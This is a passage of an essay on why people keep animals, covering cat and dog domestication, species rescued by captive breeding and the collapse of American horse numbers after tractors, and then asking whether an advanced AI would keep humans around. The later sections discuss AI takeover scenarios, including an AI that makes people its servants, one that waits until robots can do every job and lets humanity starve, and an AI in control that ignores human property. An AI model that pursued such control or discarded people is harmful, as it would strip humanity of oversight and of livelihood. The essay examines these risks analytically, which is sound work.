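*The dispersal of domestic cats from North Africa to Europe* (De Martino, Schmölcke and colleagues, 2025) dates the arrival of domestic cats in mainland Europe to only about 2,000 years ago. Until recently, most researchers thought that farmers from the Near East had brought them 6,000 or 7,000 years ago. The team sampled 225 cats from 97 archaeological sites and recovered genomes from 87 ancient and modern animals. The supposed early domestic cats of south-eastern Europe and Turkey were European wildcats with 9 to 34 percent African wildcat ancestry. Domestic cats are genetically closest to the wildcats of North Africa. An earlier, separate migration from North Africa brought the ancestors of Sardinia's present wildcats.

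The new dates leave several possible reasons for keeping cats. In *Later than expected*, a press release from Bavaria's natural history collections (SNSB), the archaeologist Joris Peters suggests that North African wildcats settled in farming villages and ports because of the mice, rats and fish waste, and got used to people there. If so, cats were useful for catching mice from the beginning, though nobody had to plan it.

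Religion may also have influenced the domestication of cats. The Institute of Natural Sciences' *The domestic cat only arrived in Europe 2,000 years ago* suggests that the cult of the cat goddess Bastet played a part, and mentions cats that Egyptians buried at Hierakonpolis around 3700 BC. The same cemetery held baboons, elephants and hippopotamuses, so those cats may have belonged to an early ruler's menagerie. Being sacred protected some animals, but Egyptian temples much later bred cats in large numbers, and priests killed many of them young to sell as mummies to worshippers.

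### Animals that settled near people

Some animals lived off human settlements without anyone deciding to keep them. Larson and Fuller put the dog in this group. In their account, wolves began to follow hunters to eat what the hunters left behind, just as some wolves in North America follow migrating caribou. The wolves that followed hunters gradually became different from other wolves, even though they sometimes interbred with them.

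Serpell rejects the idea that wolves were domesticated by feeding at rubbish heaps. At the height of the last ice age, fewer than 30,000 people may have lived in Europe, in small bands that moved often. A breeding wolf needs up to six or seven pounds of meat a day, so a pack of six would need about 40 pounds. A band of 25 people eating two pounds each would eat only 50, so it would have had to throw away almost as much meat as it ate. Serpell adds that recent hunting peoples avoid leaving remains lying about, and that wolves without fear of people are dangerous. French archives record more than 3,000 fatal wolf attacks between the fifteenth and twentieth centuries.

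He prefers Galton's idea that people adopted wolf pups. People can get only about a fifth of their energy from protein, so he suggests that northern hunters had lean meat to spare in winter and gave it to their wolves. But surplus meat would have fed scavengers too, so it supports both theories. The rubbish-heap argument is weak against Larson and Fuller's version, because wolves that follow hunters can feed at the kill site.

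Whichever theory is right, people were caring for dogs very early. A young dog buried with two people at Bonn-Oberkassel in Germany about 14,000 years ago had survived repeated bouts of serious illness, probably distemper, for at least six weeks. The researchers who examined its teeth think it could not have lived so long without intensive nursing, and conclude that its owners nursed it out of affection. The puppy could not have helped in a hunt while it was sick, though its owners may have hoped it would recover and help later.

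When conditions change, animals that people haven't chosen to keep have no one to look after them. In China, leopard cats, a small wild species, lived around farming villages for more than 3,000 years, presumably eating the rodents. According to Scientific American, they later left, possibly because a change in climate disrupted farming and reduced their food. People there now keep domestic cats, which arrived along the Silk Road about 1,400 years ago.

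### Species that people bred to save them

In the twentieth century people began to breed some wild animals mainly because their species were about to go extinct. Three large hoofed mammals survived only because of this.

| Species | Low point | Now | Who kept the survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Père David's deer | 18 animals in the founding herd, about 1900 | More than 10,000 | An English duke |
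| Przewalski's horse | 31 in captivity, 1945 | Between 2,000 and 3,000 | Zoos, mainly Munich and Prague |
| European bison | 54 in captivity, 1920s | About 10,000 | Zoos and private parks |

Père David's deer had probably vanished from the wild in China long before the French missionary Armand David saw some in 1865, over the wall of the emperor's hunting park near Beijing. The emperors' guards had protected the herd for centuries. In the 1890s a flood broke the wall, and hungry people ate the deer that got out. In 1900 soldiers killed nearly all the rest. The Duke of Bedford then gathered 18 deer from European zoos at his estate, Woburn Abbey. During the First World War feed ran short and his herd fell from about 90 to about 50. Descendants of the herd went back to China in 1985.

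Przewalski's horse, the wild horse of Mongolia, disappeared from the wild in the late 1960s. All Przewalski's horses alive today descend from about a dozen that collectors caught around 1900, some of them for Friedrich Falz-Fein, the Ukrainian landowner who also kept eland. His herd died out during the Second World War. Zoos began returning horses to Mongolia in 1992.

By the twentieth century European bison survived in the wild in only two places, the western Caucasus and the forest of Białowieża, on what is now the border between Poland and Belarus. Polish kings and Russian tsars had reserved the Białowieża herd for their own hunting. Soldiers and poachers killed the last wild bison there during and just after the First World War, and the Caucasus herd was gone by about 1927. In 1923 zoologists and bison owners formed a society to save the species and began a register of every surviving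 animal. All European bison alive today descend from 12 of those animals. Foresters began returning bison to the wild in Białowieża in 1952.

Royal protectors kept the deer and the bison alive for centuries for prestige, and both populations collapsed within a few years when those protectors lost control. All three species came close to extinction in wartime, when people had little food to spare and nobody could guard the animals. War also destroys livestock, but farmers restock afterwards because they need the animals. Nobody needed the bison, so its recovery depended on a few people who cared that it was disappearing.

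These cases don't show that conscience usually saves a species. The last quagga, a kind of zebra with stripes only on its front half, died in the Amsterdam zoo in 1883, and the staff don't seem to have known it was the last one. The last known passenger pigeon and the last known thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, also died in zoos. The rescuers also had mixed motives, since visitors pay to see rare animals and the duke was proud of his deer.

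Far fewer animals are kept this way than are farmed. There are roughly 150,000 cattle in the world for every European bison. People also manage the two species for nearly opposite purposes. Bison breeders try to preserve the wild animals' traits, as the condor breeders did, so bison and condors are kept without being domesticated.

### Whether affection is a use

People have often kept animals that gave them no food, materials or labour. If company, prestige, curiosity and a clear conscience also count as uses, no kept animal could be a counterexample to the claim that people keep only useful animals.

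A more informative test is whether the keeper would accept a substitute. A household that wants meat can get it from goats instead of gazelles. A chief who keeps an impressive animal for prestige can replace it with another. A Madiha child whose parakeet dies gets a new one. But most people would refuse to swap the family dog for one that behaved better, and a zoologist who wants the European bison to survive can't accept cattle instead. Philosophers say the animal has instrumental value in the first group of cases and final value in the second, where the keeper values it for its own sake.

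A farmer compares the herd's return, after upkeep, with what the best substitute would give. Someone who values the animal itself doesn't make that comparison, so a better substitute doesn't threaten the animal. The keeper still has to be able to afford the upkeep. If each of Europe's 10,000 or so bison cost 1,000 euros a year to look after, the total would be 10 million euros, less than a millionth of what Europe produces in a year. A hungry village could not have afforded to keep animals this way. The claim therefore holds only as an economic tendency. Animals that people value for their own sake are safe while they are cheap relative to their keepers' wealth, and at risk when the keepers become poor or stop caring about them.

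Affection can also support very large animal populations. People keep hundreds of millions of dogs and cats that do no work, and Americans alone spend about 150 billion dollars a year on their pets. But an owner can be fond of only so many animals, so the number of pets depends on the number of people. Affection also favours appealing animals, and it doesn't guarantee good treatment. Owners usually prevent their pets from breeding, and breeders have given pugs and bulldogs such flat faces that many of them struggle to breathe.

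A pet's affection is useful to an owner who wants company, but keeping the pet may slightly reduce the owner's reproductive success. Serpell suggests that pet-keeping is a by-product of people's instinct to help raise one another's children, which sometimes extends to a wolf pup. Similarly, workers in some ant nests feed the caterpillars of certain blue butterflies as if they were ant larvae and get nothing in return.

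Those ants are deceived, though. When ants look after another species without being deceived, as they do with aphids, they get food from it. Herzog (2014), in *Biology, Culture, and the Origins of Pet-Keeping*, finds that keeping pets is rare or absent in other species. Many animals are stronger than their neighbours, but hardly any keep a weaker species simply because they like it. People do, probably because of something particular to human minds and cultures.

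## What happened to working animals when machines replaced them

Horses show how much affection can do for an animal whose work is taken over by machines, because people were fond of horses as well as using them. Engines took over most of their work within a few decades. The United States has good counts of its horses from the years that followed. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the horse's decline as a warning about AI.

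### The fall in American horse numbers

The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a study of how the tractor spread. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) gives counts at five-year intervals, some of which appear below.

| Year | Horses and mules (millions) |
|---|---|
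| 1900 | 21.5 |
| 1915 | 26.5 |
| 1930 | 18.9 |
| 1945 | 11.6 |
| 1960 | 3.1 |

City horses declined first. There were about 3.45 million horses off the farm in 1910 and 380,000 in 1925, when the number of farm horses had just begun to fall. Cars and lorries could do nearly everything a city horse did, but early tractors were huge and could plough a field but not weed between rows of growing maize. The first tractor that could do both, the Farmall, went on sale in 1924, and rubber tyres, which made tractors good for hauling, arrived in 1932. Until then a farmer with a tractor still needed a team. Even in 1940, about four-fifths of the farms with tractors also had horses or mules. Tractors supplied 11 percent of the pulling power on American farms in 1920, 65 percent in 1940 and 97 percent in 1960.

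### How the decline worked

The tractor lowered the value of a horse's work but not the amount the horse ate. A grown farm horse needed the crop from about three acres a year, as well as pasture, whether or not it worked. Farm families and their hired hands also spent 792 million hours looking after horses and mules in 1944, or about 63 hours per animal. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, cites a study from the South in which tractors cut the running costs of some jobs by up to half compared with mules.

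Farmers didn't all switch to tractors at once, partly because horses became cheaper. Adjusted for inflation, a grown horse was worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. Feed prices fell too, partly because tractors helped farmers grow more. A farmer who already owned a team could therefore keep using it for about the same cost as a tractor. Cheap horses and feed from the Great Plains, where tractors spread early, also delayed the switch in the South.

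Breeders reacted much faster. Raising a horse to working age takes about three years and is profitable only if the grown horse sells for more than it cost to raise. Olmstead and Rhode call the ratio of the sale price to the cost of raising the horse "Dobbin's q", a pun on Tobin's q, the ratio of an asset's market price to its replacement cost. If a horse costs $100 to raise and sells for $80, the ratio is 0.8, and buying a horse is cheaper than breeding one. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a lasting 10 percent fall in the ratio reduced the share of foals in the population by about 7 to 9 percent. In six major breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and jacks (the male donkeys that sire mules) typically fell by more than two-thirds between about 1915 and the mid-1920s.

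In 1931 the Department of Agriculture estimated that the country needed 1.3 million foals a year to maintain its horses and mules, and that breeders were producing about half that number, a shortfall of roughly 650,000 a year. Kilby's counts fell by an average of about 640,000 a year between 1925 and 1930, so the drop in breeding can account for nearly the whole decline. Owners did not have to kill more horses than usual. Because fewer young animals were joining the herd, the average age rose from about 9 in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935.

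Slaughter became important later. Federally inspected plants killed about 19,000 horses and mules in 1940 and 357,000 in 1952, mostly to make dog and cat food. Csorba calculates that slaughter accounted for 6 percent of the animals that "disappeared" from farms in 1940 and 49 percent in 1956. But Csorba counts only the net fall in the population as disappearances. Because foals were still being born, more animals must have died or left than Csorba counts, so the true share slaughtered was lower.

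Slaughter did speed up the decline in the 1950s. The 1931 estimate implies that about 7 percent of the animals died each year. At that rate, the population would have fallen by 30 percent between 1950 and 1955 even if no foals had been born. It fell by 43 percent, though the herd was old by then, so more animals than usual may have died naturally.

Olmstead and Rhode think farmers' attachment to their horses slowed the shift from horses to tractors, since many kept their old animals after buying a tractor and sent few to slaughter before the late 1940s. In 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year. Many horses seem to have lived out their lives because farmers were fond of them, but that fondness gave farmers little reason to breed replacements.

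### The land that had grown horse feed

The cropland American farmers used to feed horses and mules peaked in 1915 at 93 million acres, an area slightly larger than Germany. About 14 million of those acres fed animals in cities and mines. Olmstead and Rhode's *Cropland-acreage harvested and indexes of cropland use and production per acre*, a table in *Historical Statistics of the United States*, gives yearly figures for cropland use.

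| Crops harvested for | 1910 (million acres) | 1930 (million acres) | 1960 (million acres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse and mule feed | 88 | 65 | 5 |
| Export | 37 | 39 | 64 |
| Other use within the country | 200 | 265 | 255 |
| Total | 325 | 369 | 324 |

Farmers harvested almost the same total area in 1960 as in 1910, but feed for horses and mules took up 83 million fewer acres, while exports took up 27 million more and other domestic crops 55 million more. Those domestic crops included feed for cattle, pigs and chickens, so some of the land passed from horses to other animals. Horses and mules had also grazed about 80 million acres of pasture around 1910, and most of that went to dairy and beef cattle.

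Tractors ran on petrol, so replacing a pair of horses with a tractor freed about six acres of cropland that had grown their feed. The farmer could use this land to produce cattle, wheat or cotton for sale, so he had good reason to stop feeding the horses even before they wore out. Meanwhile, the American population almost doubled, from 92 million to about 180 million, and higher yields per acre did more than the freed land to feed the extra people.

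### Who keeps horses now

Horse numbers began to recover after the 1950s as more Americans took up riding for pleasure. Kilby cites a survey done for the American Horse Council, an industry group, that put the total at 9.2 million in 2003.

| Main reason for keeping the animals | Number, about 2003–2006 |
|---|---|
| Recreation | 3.9 million |
| Showing and competition | 2.7 million |
| Racing | 0.8 million |
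| Other, including farm and ranch work | 1.8 million |
| Legal protection of wild herds | 0.06 million |

The counts are uncertain. The national farm census found only 3.75 million horses, donkeys and mules in 2002 because it leaves out most people who keep a horse or two at home. The categories also overlap, since a horse that someone rides for fun may be a companion too.

Sport can support horses even after machines replace them on farms, because a horse race needs horses. Breeders registered about 2,000 Thoroughbred foals a year in the 1920s and more than 50,000 by the late 1980s, according to the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024). The increase began as farm horses were starting to disappear and continued long after most had gone.

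Horses kept out of affection are harder to count, because few owners give affection as a horse's purpose. In a 2022 survey of almost 28,000 horse people from 116 countries, summarised in EquiManagement's *Business Briefs*, two-thirds described their horse as a partner or family member and 1 percent called it a work animal. People who answer such a survey are probably fonder of horses than most owners. More direct evidence comes from the University of Kentucky's *2022 Kentucky Equine Survey*, which found that 32,500 of the state's 209,500 horses, ponies, donkeys and mules were idle, retired or otherwise not working, though someone was still paying to feed them.

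Only a small minority of American horses are now kept for work. Traditional working horses account for about 5 percent of the money that the horse industry directly adds to the economy, according to the American Horse Council's *2023 Economic Impact Study* (2023). Some of these horses belong to the Amish, a Christian community that mostly avoids motor vehicles. Kilby estimates that the Amish keep at least 47,000 horses and mules, assuming they own as many per person as Americans did in 1910. Ranchers kept using horses on rough ground long after crop farmers gave them up, but the farm lender Farmer Mac reports that many are now switching to off-road vehicles, which don't need feed or rest.

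Mules declined much more than horses, partly because few people race or show them. The United States had nearly 6 million mules in 1925, according to Klinkenborg's *6 Million Mules* (2017). Kilby's figures imply about 200,000 in the early 2000s, and Klinkenborg gives only 28,000. Even the higher number is about 3 percent of the 1925 population, while the horse population is still roughly 40 percent of what it was then. Mules are also sterile, so somebody has to decide to mate a mare with a donkey to get each new one.

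The wild horses and burros (small donkeys) of the American West descend from animals that escaped or were set free. Until the 1960s people could round them up and sell them for pet food. A 1971 act of Congress protects them and places them under federal management. In 2004 Congress allowed the government to sell those that nobody would adopt, with no conditions on what the buyer did with them. By early 2006 about 32,000 lived on public land. Another 26,000 were in government holding facilities because the land could not feed them all and too few people wanted to adopt one. Keeping the captured animals cost $20 million in 2005, or more than $700 each. By 2024 there were more than 70,000 animals on the land and over 60,000 in holding.

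The law preserved these herds, but they are tiny compared with the privately owned horse population, which depends on what people can afford. That population fell from 9.2 million in 2003 to 7.2 million in the 2017 study and 6.65 million in the 2023 study. Oklahoma State University Extension's *Oklahoma Horse Industry Trends* links much of the first drop to the economic downturn of the late 2000s. Registrations of new foals in the main breeds fell by 55 percent between 2001 and 2022.

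People therefore kept horses after most of the work ended, but far fewer of them. Owners reduced the numbers mainly by not breeding replacements, and the species never came near extinction. Unwanted horses had less protection. The last American plants that slaughtered horses for people to eat closed in 2007, and dealers then sent more than 100,000 horses a year to plants in Mexico and Canada.

### Dogs, oxen and pigeons

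The turnspit was a small dog with a long body and short legs that ran inside a wheel on the kitchen wall to turn meat in front of the fire. English writers mentioned it as early as 1576, and it was common in large British kitchens in the eighteenth century. Clockwork and smoke-driven machines then took over the job, and by 1900 the dog, unlike the horse, had disappeared. It would have cost little to feed, so upkeep alone doesn't explain why. People thought it ugly and associated it with kitchen drudgery, and families who wanted a pet could choose other dogs. But nobody counted turnspits, and they may have been a loose type rather than a separate breed, in which case some of their descendants could be living as ordinary terriers.

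When a tractor replaced a farmer's oxen, which are usually castrated male cattle, the farmer could still fatten them and sell them for beef, and cows went on giving milk and calves. Breeders turned some European draught cattle, such as the Italian Chianina, into beef breeds. Cattle as a whole did not decline when ox teams did, and in the United States they took over much of the horses' pasture.

India is a harder test, because most of its states forbid killing cows and many also protect bulls and oxen. The national livestock census counted about 68 million male cattle in 2012 and 47 million in 2019, as tractors spread. Over the same years, the number of females rose from about 123 million to 145 million because farmers wanted milk. Farmers couldn't stop breeding males, since about half of all calves are male. The laws made it harder to dispose of unwanted males but didn't make anyone pay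 for their feed, and many were probably neglected, abandoned or sold for illegal slaughter. The 2019 census also found about 5 million stray cattle.

Radio and the telephone replaced messenger pigeons. Britain used roughly a quarter of a million of them in the Second World War, and the US Army closed its pigeon service in 1957, selling most of the remaining birds and giving a few with war records to zoos. Police in the Indian state of Odisha carried messages by pigeon until the early 2000s and still keep about a hundred birds for ceremonies. Far more pigeons survived because people already raced them. In 2020 a Chinese buyer paid 1.6 million euros for a Belgian racing pigeon. But the sport has shrunk in Belgium, where it began, and the country now has perhaps a tenth as many pigeon racers as it did after the war. Like horses, pigeons survived through a hobby, and their numbers now depend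 on how many people take it up.

### Donkeys in China

China had about 11 million donkeys in the early 1990s and has fewer than 2 million now. Small tractors and three-wheeled motor vehicles took over their work. During the same period the price of donkey skin rose steeply, because manufacturers boil it to make *ejiao*, a gelatine taken as a traditional medicine and, increasingly, as a health food. The higher price gave farmers a reason to breed more donkeys, but the number still fell, so a new use is not always enough to save an animal.

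Part of the explanation is slow growth, which was also an obstacle to domesticating elephants. A female donkey is pregnant for about a year, has one foal at a time, and may raise two foals every three years. The Donkey Sanctuary, a British charity, estimates that the skin industry uses at least 5 million skins a year. Supplying them from a stable herd would take about 7.5 million breeding females, plus some 10 million young animals if each grew for two years before slaughter. Each donkey yields one skin, and farmers no longer get years of work from the animal while they wait for it. Cattle and sheep are often more profitable.

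A high price for donkey skins encourages farmers to sell their breeding females, which raises supply for a year and lowers it in later years. Manufacturers turned to imported skins, mainly from Africa, where many families still depend on donkeys to carry water and goods. Thieves began stealing the animals, and in 2024 the African Union agreed to ban the slaughter of donkeys for their skins. Demand for an animal's body can reduce its numbers if killing the existing animals is cheaper than raising new ones.

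### Breeds lost when their use ended

A species can survive while the breeds that people developed for a particular job disappear. The Yorkshire Coach Horse, a carriage horse, died out in the 1930s when its wealthy owners bought cars. The Suffolk Punch, a heavy plough horse from eastern England, nearly died out too, with only nine foals registered in 1966, though riding horses did well over the same decades. A few enthusiasts kept the Suffolk Punch going, but it still produces only a few dozen foals a year.

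In 2015, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the United Nations agency that tracks livestock, reported that 7 percent of about 8,800 recorded breeds worldwide were extinct and 17 percent were at risk. Roughly, a breed is at risk if it has no more than 1,000 breeding females or 20 breeding males. For another 58 percent, the FAO didn't have enough recent data to tell. Nearly 100 breeds had died out since 2000.

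Machines caused only some of these losses. Farmers replaced many breeds with ones that gave more milk or meat, or crossed them with those breeds until the old type was gone. The FAO's totals don't separate these causes, so we can't tell from them how many breeds disappeared because of engines. They do show that an animal can be replaced by a better one as well as by a machine, even when people still want what it produces.

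## What people could supply to an advanced AI

Farmers gave up horses because tractors did the same work with less upkeep. If an advanced AI kept people only for their usefulness, people would face the same test. The value they provided, minus their upkeep, would have to exceed what the AI could get by giving the same resources to the best substitute, which would be a robot, a computer or another AI system.

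This test assumes that the AI controls the resources and has no other reason to keep people. People might be able to bargain with the AI, or it might value them for their own sake, but neither possibility depends on their being useful workers.

### Physical work and the chip supply chain

AI currently needs people to mine the metals, run the power stations, build the data centres and make the chips. The most advanced chips depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts. Robots carry silicon wafers around chip factories, but people install the machines, repair them and work out why a batch has failed.

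In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* (2026), an extract from his book on AI, the biophysicist Gregory Stock finds people's usefulness to an AI reassuring. He imagines a moderately intelligent AI that makes people its servants. It has them build power plants, chip factories and data storage, and do the mining, which is too messy for robots. Stock points out that people already do all of this voluntarily, and he sees no reason for an AI to get rid of such willing and cheap servants.

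That describes the present well, but people would keep this advantage only until something else could do the work. Stock also describes how an AI could get rid of people if it wanted to. It would wait a hundred years while people built robots and trained them to do every human job, then switch itself off until most of humanity had starved. He doesn't expect this to happen. Even if the AI harmed nobody, people would have spent the century building their own replacements. Horses also benefited from the railways at first, because trains brought more goods to town and horses hauled them from the station.

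AI will probably replace people who work at a computer before robots replace physical workers. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, a forecast for company executives, the analyst Hinchcliffe (2026) expects a worldwide shock to mental work, followed by a wave of humanoid robots. Electricians and miners may therefore stay useful for longer than accountants.

An AI that depended on human workers wouldn't need all of humanity. If the supply chain for chips and power took 100 million workers, and another 200 million people fed, taught and nursed them, the total would be less than 4 percent of the people now alive.

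### Mental work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent managed 2.5 percent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for two other leading models. The best agent still fails on most projects, but the top success rate has risen more than sixteenfold in about a year.

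Employment has changed much less. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, estimated how exposed American companies are to AI agents from how closely their share prices move with the amount of work that agents do. A company one standard deviation more exposed than average had 2.11 percent lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months and 3.20 percent lower growth over nine. The difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs, with no significant effect on senior ones. Share prices measure exposure only indirectly, and job advertisements are only one part of employment.

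Surveys of companies show that AI has changed employment little overall. Orrell (2026), in *The Daily Scrape*, summarises a survey in which 78 percent of firms used AI, but executives reported almost no net effect on employment over the previous three years. In a McKinsey survey that Rike and Buchanan (2026) quote in *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*, 14 percent of respondents said AI had shrunk their workforce, and two-thirds reported little or no change. Some people have gained work. *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours.

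These figures show that people are still useful alongside AI, as horses were on most farms with early tractors. They are weaker evidence of what happens when AI can do the whole job.

Checking what AI produces is one mental task that may remain for people. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, people's capacity to verify it becomes the scarce resource. They expect that capacity to erode. If companies stop hiring juniors, fewer people gain the experience to become experts, and today's experts are recording what they know in data that can train their replacements. Using AI to check AI gives false confidence, because similar systems tend to miss the same errors.

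People who can check an AI's work are useful to other people, who want to know that the AI has done what they meant. An AI with aims of its own wouldn't need anyone to confirm that it was serving human aims. It would want to find its own mistakes, but people could help with that only as long as they noticed errors that it and its other tools missed.

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky think that period will be short. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points to chess, where a person working with an AI now plays better than a person alone but worse than the AI alone. It adds that doctors who combine their own knowledge with an AI's often diagnose patients less accurately than the AI does alone. The chess example shows that adding a person to a strong system can make the result worse even when the person is an expert, but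 it is weak evidence about running a factory because chess is a narrow game with clear rules.

### Different views and knowledge of evolved minds

People might be valuable because they think differently from AI. Soares and Yudkowsky reply that an AI could get more varied advice by designing many kinds of AI mind, which could differ from one another more than people do and use less energy. Nobody has shown this is possible, and the problem of shared errors suggests it isn't easy with today's methods.

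Even if human advice is hard to replace, it takes few people to provide it. Suppose each adviser has an average squared error of 1, the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of 0.3, and no bias is shared by all of them. The average of *n* advisers then has a squared error of 0.3 + 0.7/*n*, which is 0.307 for 100 advisers and 0.300 for eight billion. An AI that kept people for their judgement would therefore get almost all the benefit from the first hundred. It might want a hundred for each of a thousand subjects, but that would still be at most 100,000 people, about the population of a large town.

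An AI might also want to study human minds, languages and societies to learn how intelligent life evolves, since people are the only known example. However, it would need to collect this information only once, just as a herder can take a goat's meat only once. Books, recordings, genomes and brain scans would supply much of it. Living people could answer new questions, which is a reason to keep some people alive, but not everyone.

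### Comparative advantage

These tests compare how well an AI and a person could do each job, but an AI that could do every job better might still gain from human work. Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because they have different opportunity costs, meaning what each gives up by doing one thing instead of another.

Suppose an AI has 100 hours of computing a week. In an hour it can make 20 engineering designs or use robots to make 10 repairs. A person works 40 hours a week and can make 1 design or 2 repairs in an hour. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 2 designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only half a design.

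If the person spends the week on repairs, they complete 80. The AI would need 8 hours to do the same repairs, and it could make 160 designs in that time. The person could make 40 designs in a week. Any payment between 40 and 160 designs for the repairs therefore leaves both better off.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) applies this to jobs, arguing that people could keep well-paid work even if AI did every task better. In his example, one unit of computing can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times better at medicine, but using it there produces $1,000 less than using it in engineering. If the person sees the patient and the AI does the engineering, the total is $2,200.

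The argument works because computing is limited and people don't use any. Critics often tell Smith that computing will become so cheap that the limit won't matter. He replies that a richer society finds more valuable things to do with AI, so more is lost by taking it away from its best use. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* adds that chips may be approaching physical limits, and estimates that transistors could become only about 140 times denser before their gates were as small as a single carbon atom. That limits how much one chip can do, but factories could still make more chips.

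Second Thoughts, a blog on the future of AI, objects that people do lower-quality work and take time to manage. A reader replied that AI's better work would be too expensive to buy, because it would take the AI away from research on fusion or disease. This reply addresses the quality of people's work better than the time it takes to manage them, as the next table shows. In the right-hand column, the AI has become ten times faster at both tasks and the person hasn't changed.

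| | At first | After the AI speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Designs the AI makes in an hour | 20 | 200 |
| Repairs the AI makes in an hour | 10 | 100 |
| Repairs the person makes in a week | 80 | 80 |
| AI time the person saves in a week | 8 hours | 48 minutes |
| The most the AI would pay for the week | 160 designs | 160 designs |

The person's work is still worth up to 160 designs a week, which supports Smith, but it now saves the AI only 48 minutes. If the AI needs an hour of computing to explain the job, check the work and correct any mistakes, it does better without the person. Trade is guaranteed to benefit both sides only if the gains exceed the resources used in trading.

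### Why gains from trade may not pay for food

Comparative advantage also doesn't determine whether a wage is enough to live on. Suppose a week's food costs 60 designs. In the example, a person who earns 100 can buy it. If the price then rises to 600 designs, the trade still benefits both sides, but even the highest wage the AI would pay buys only about a quarter of a week's food. Charles Dillon writes in *On comparative advantage and AGI* that the principle can be used to work out who should do which task, but not what anyone gets paid. He notes that about a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet today, even though they too have a comparative advantage in something.

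Smith allows an exception. Computing power limits only AI, but AI and people both need energy. If AI became valuable enough, its owners could bid up the price of energy until people could no longer afford fuel or food. He compares this to horses, which lost out when people found better uses for the land and labour that went into keeping them. He expects governments to step in by taxing the owners of AI or limiting the resources it can use. When he reposted the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026, he gave this risk more weight, writing that the real economic danger was AI taking the land and energy that people need.

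That remedy works only if people can enforce a limit. Smith assumes that people own the AI, though he worries that AI could come to own itself. If nobody controls an advanced AI, his exception could become the general rule.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo uses a formal model to work out what happens to wages under artificial general intelligence (AGI). He assumes that AGI can do any kind of work if it has enough computing, and that the amount of computing keeps growing. He separates "bottleneck" work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which doesn't. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, and live theatre is probably supplementary.

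In his model, AI ends up doing at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. No kind is left entirely to people, as one might expect from comparative advantage, because the number of people is fixed. If only people did repairs while AI made a thousand times more designs, the economy would run short of repairs, so it would pay to have AI do some repairs too. The cost of having AI do a repair then sets the price of every repair, including those that people do.

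A worker's wage becomes the value of the computing needed to replace them. If replacing a worker for an hour takes 10 units of computing, and each unit could otherwise produce $3 of output, the hourly wage is $30. When computing grows a thousandfold, output also grows roughly a thousandfold, but the wage stays at $30. People who do supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than the value of the computing needed to replace them, because otherwise it would be worth automating their work too. Wages therefore stay above zero, while labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

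Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers could manage about 10²¹. At 10¹⁷ per brain, eight billion people have about 800,000 times the computing power of those machines. Computing capacity would have to double about 20 times to catch up. But AI already does many jobs with far less computing than a brain is thought to use, so people could lose their lead well before that.

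Restrepo shows that workers' total earnings would be at least as high after AGI as before. Otherwise, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, run it like the old economy and earn the old wages. The argument fails if the zone needs something that AI also wants, such as land or energy. Restrepo thinks this matters little, partly because AI would help to expand the supply of both. He adds that people would own the land, so even if wages fell, their combined income from wages and rents would still rise. This assumes that people would keep their property, which an AI in control might not allow.

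In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) thinks scarce land could have a large effect on wages. He models output as A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ, where A is the level of technology, L is labour including AI, K is capital such as machines and buildings, W is land, and the three exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, wages equal what one more worker adds to output. If labour and capital both grow *n*-fold while land and technology stay the same, wages fall to *n*⁻ᶜ times their original level.

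Suppose c is 0.1 and labour and capital grow a thousandfold. Wages then fall by half, and rent per acre rises about 500-fold because so much more labour and capital is used on the same land. A worker who used to earn $50,000, and ate food from land that rented for $100 a year, would now earn $25,000 and need land that rented for $50,000. Better technology (a higher A) wouldn't close the gap, since in this model it raises wages and rents by the same proportion. People would have to find ways to grow food on much less land.

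Barnett guesses that there is about a one in three chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to survive within the next 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100 years. He thinks people could live on other income, so he doesn't conclude that they would starve. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that most people would probably be much better off, since investments would pay more as wages collapsed. Income from property would support people whether or not their work was useful, but like Restrepo's reassurance about land, this requires AI to respect what people own.

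### Land for food or for solar panels

We can make the contest for land more concrete by comparing how much food and electricity the same area yields. Our World in Data's *If the world adopted a plant-based diet* (2021) reports that feeding everyone the average diet of 2010 takes 4.1 billion hectares, and that a vegan diet would take 1 billion. For the 7 billion people alive in 2010, that is 0.59 hectares each on the average diet or 0.14 on a vegan one. Solar panels produce about 1 gigawatt-hour per hectare each year, according to Our World in Data's *Putting solar panels on land used for biofuels would produce enough electricity* (2026).

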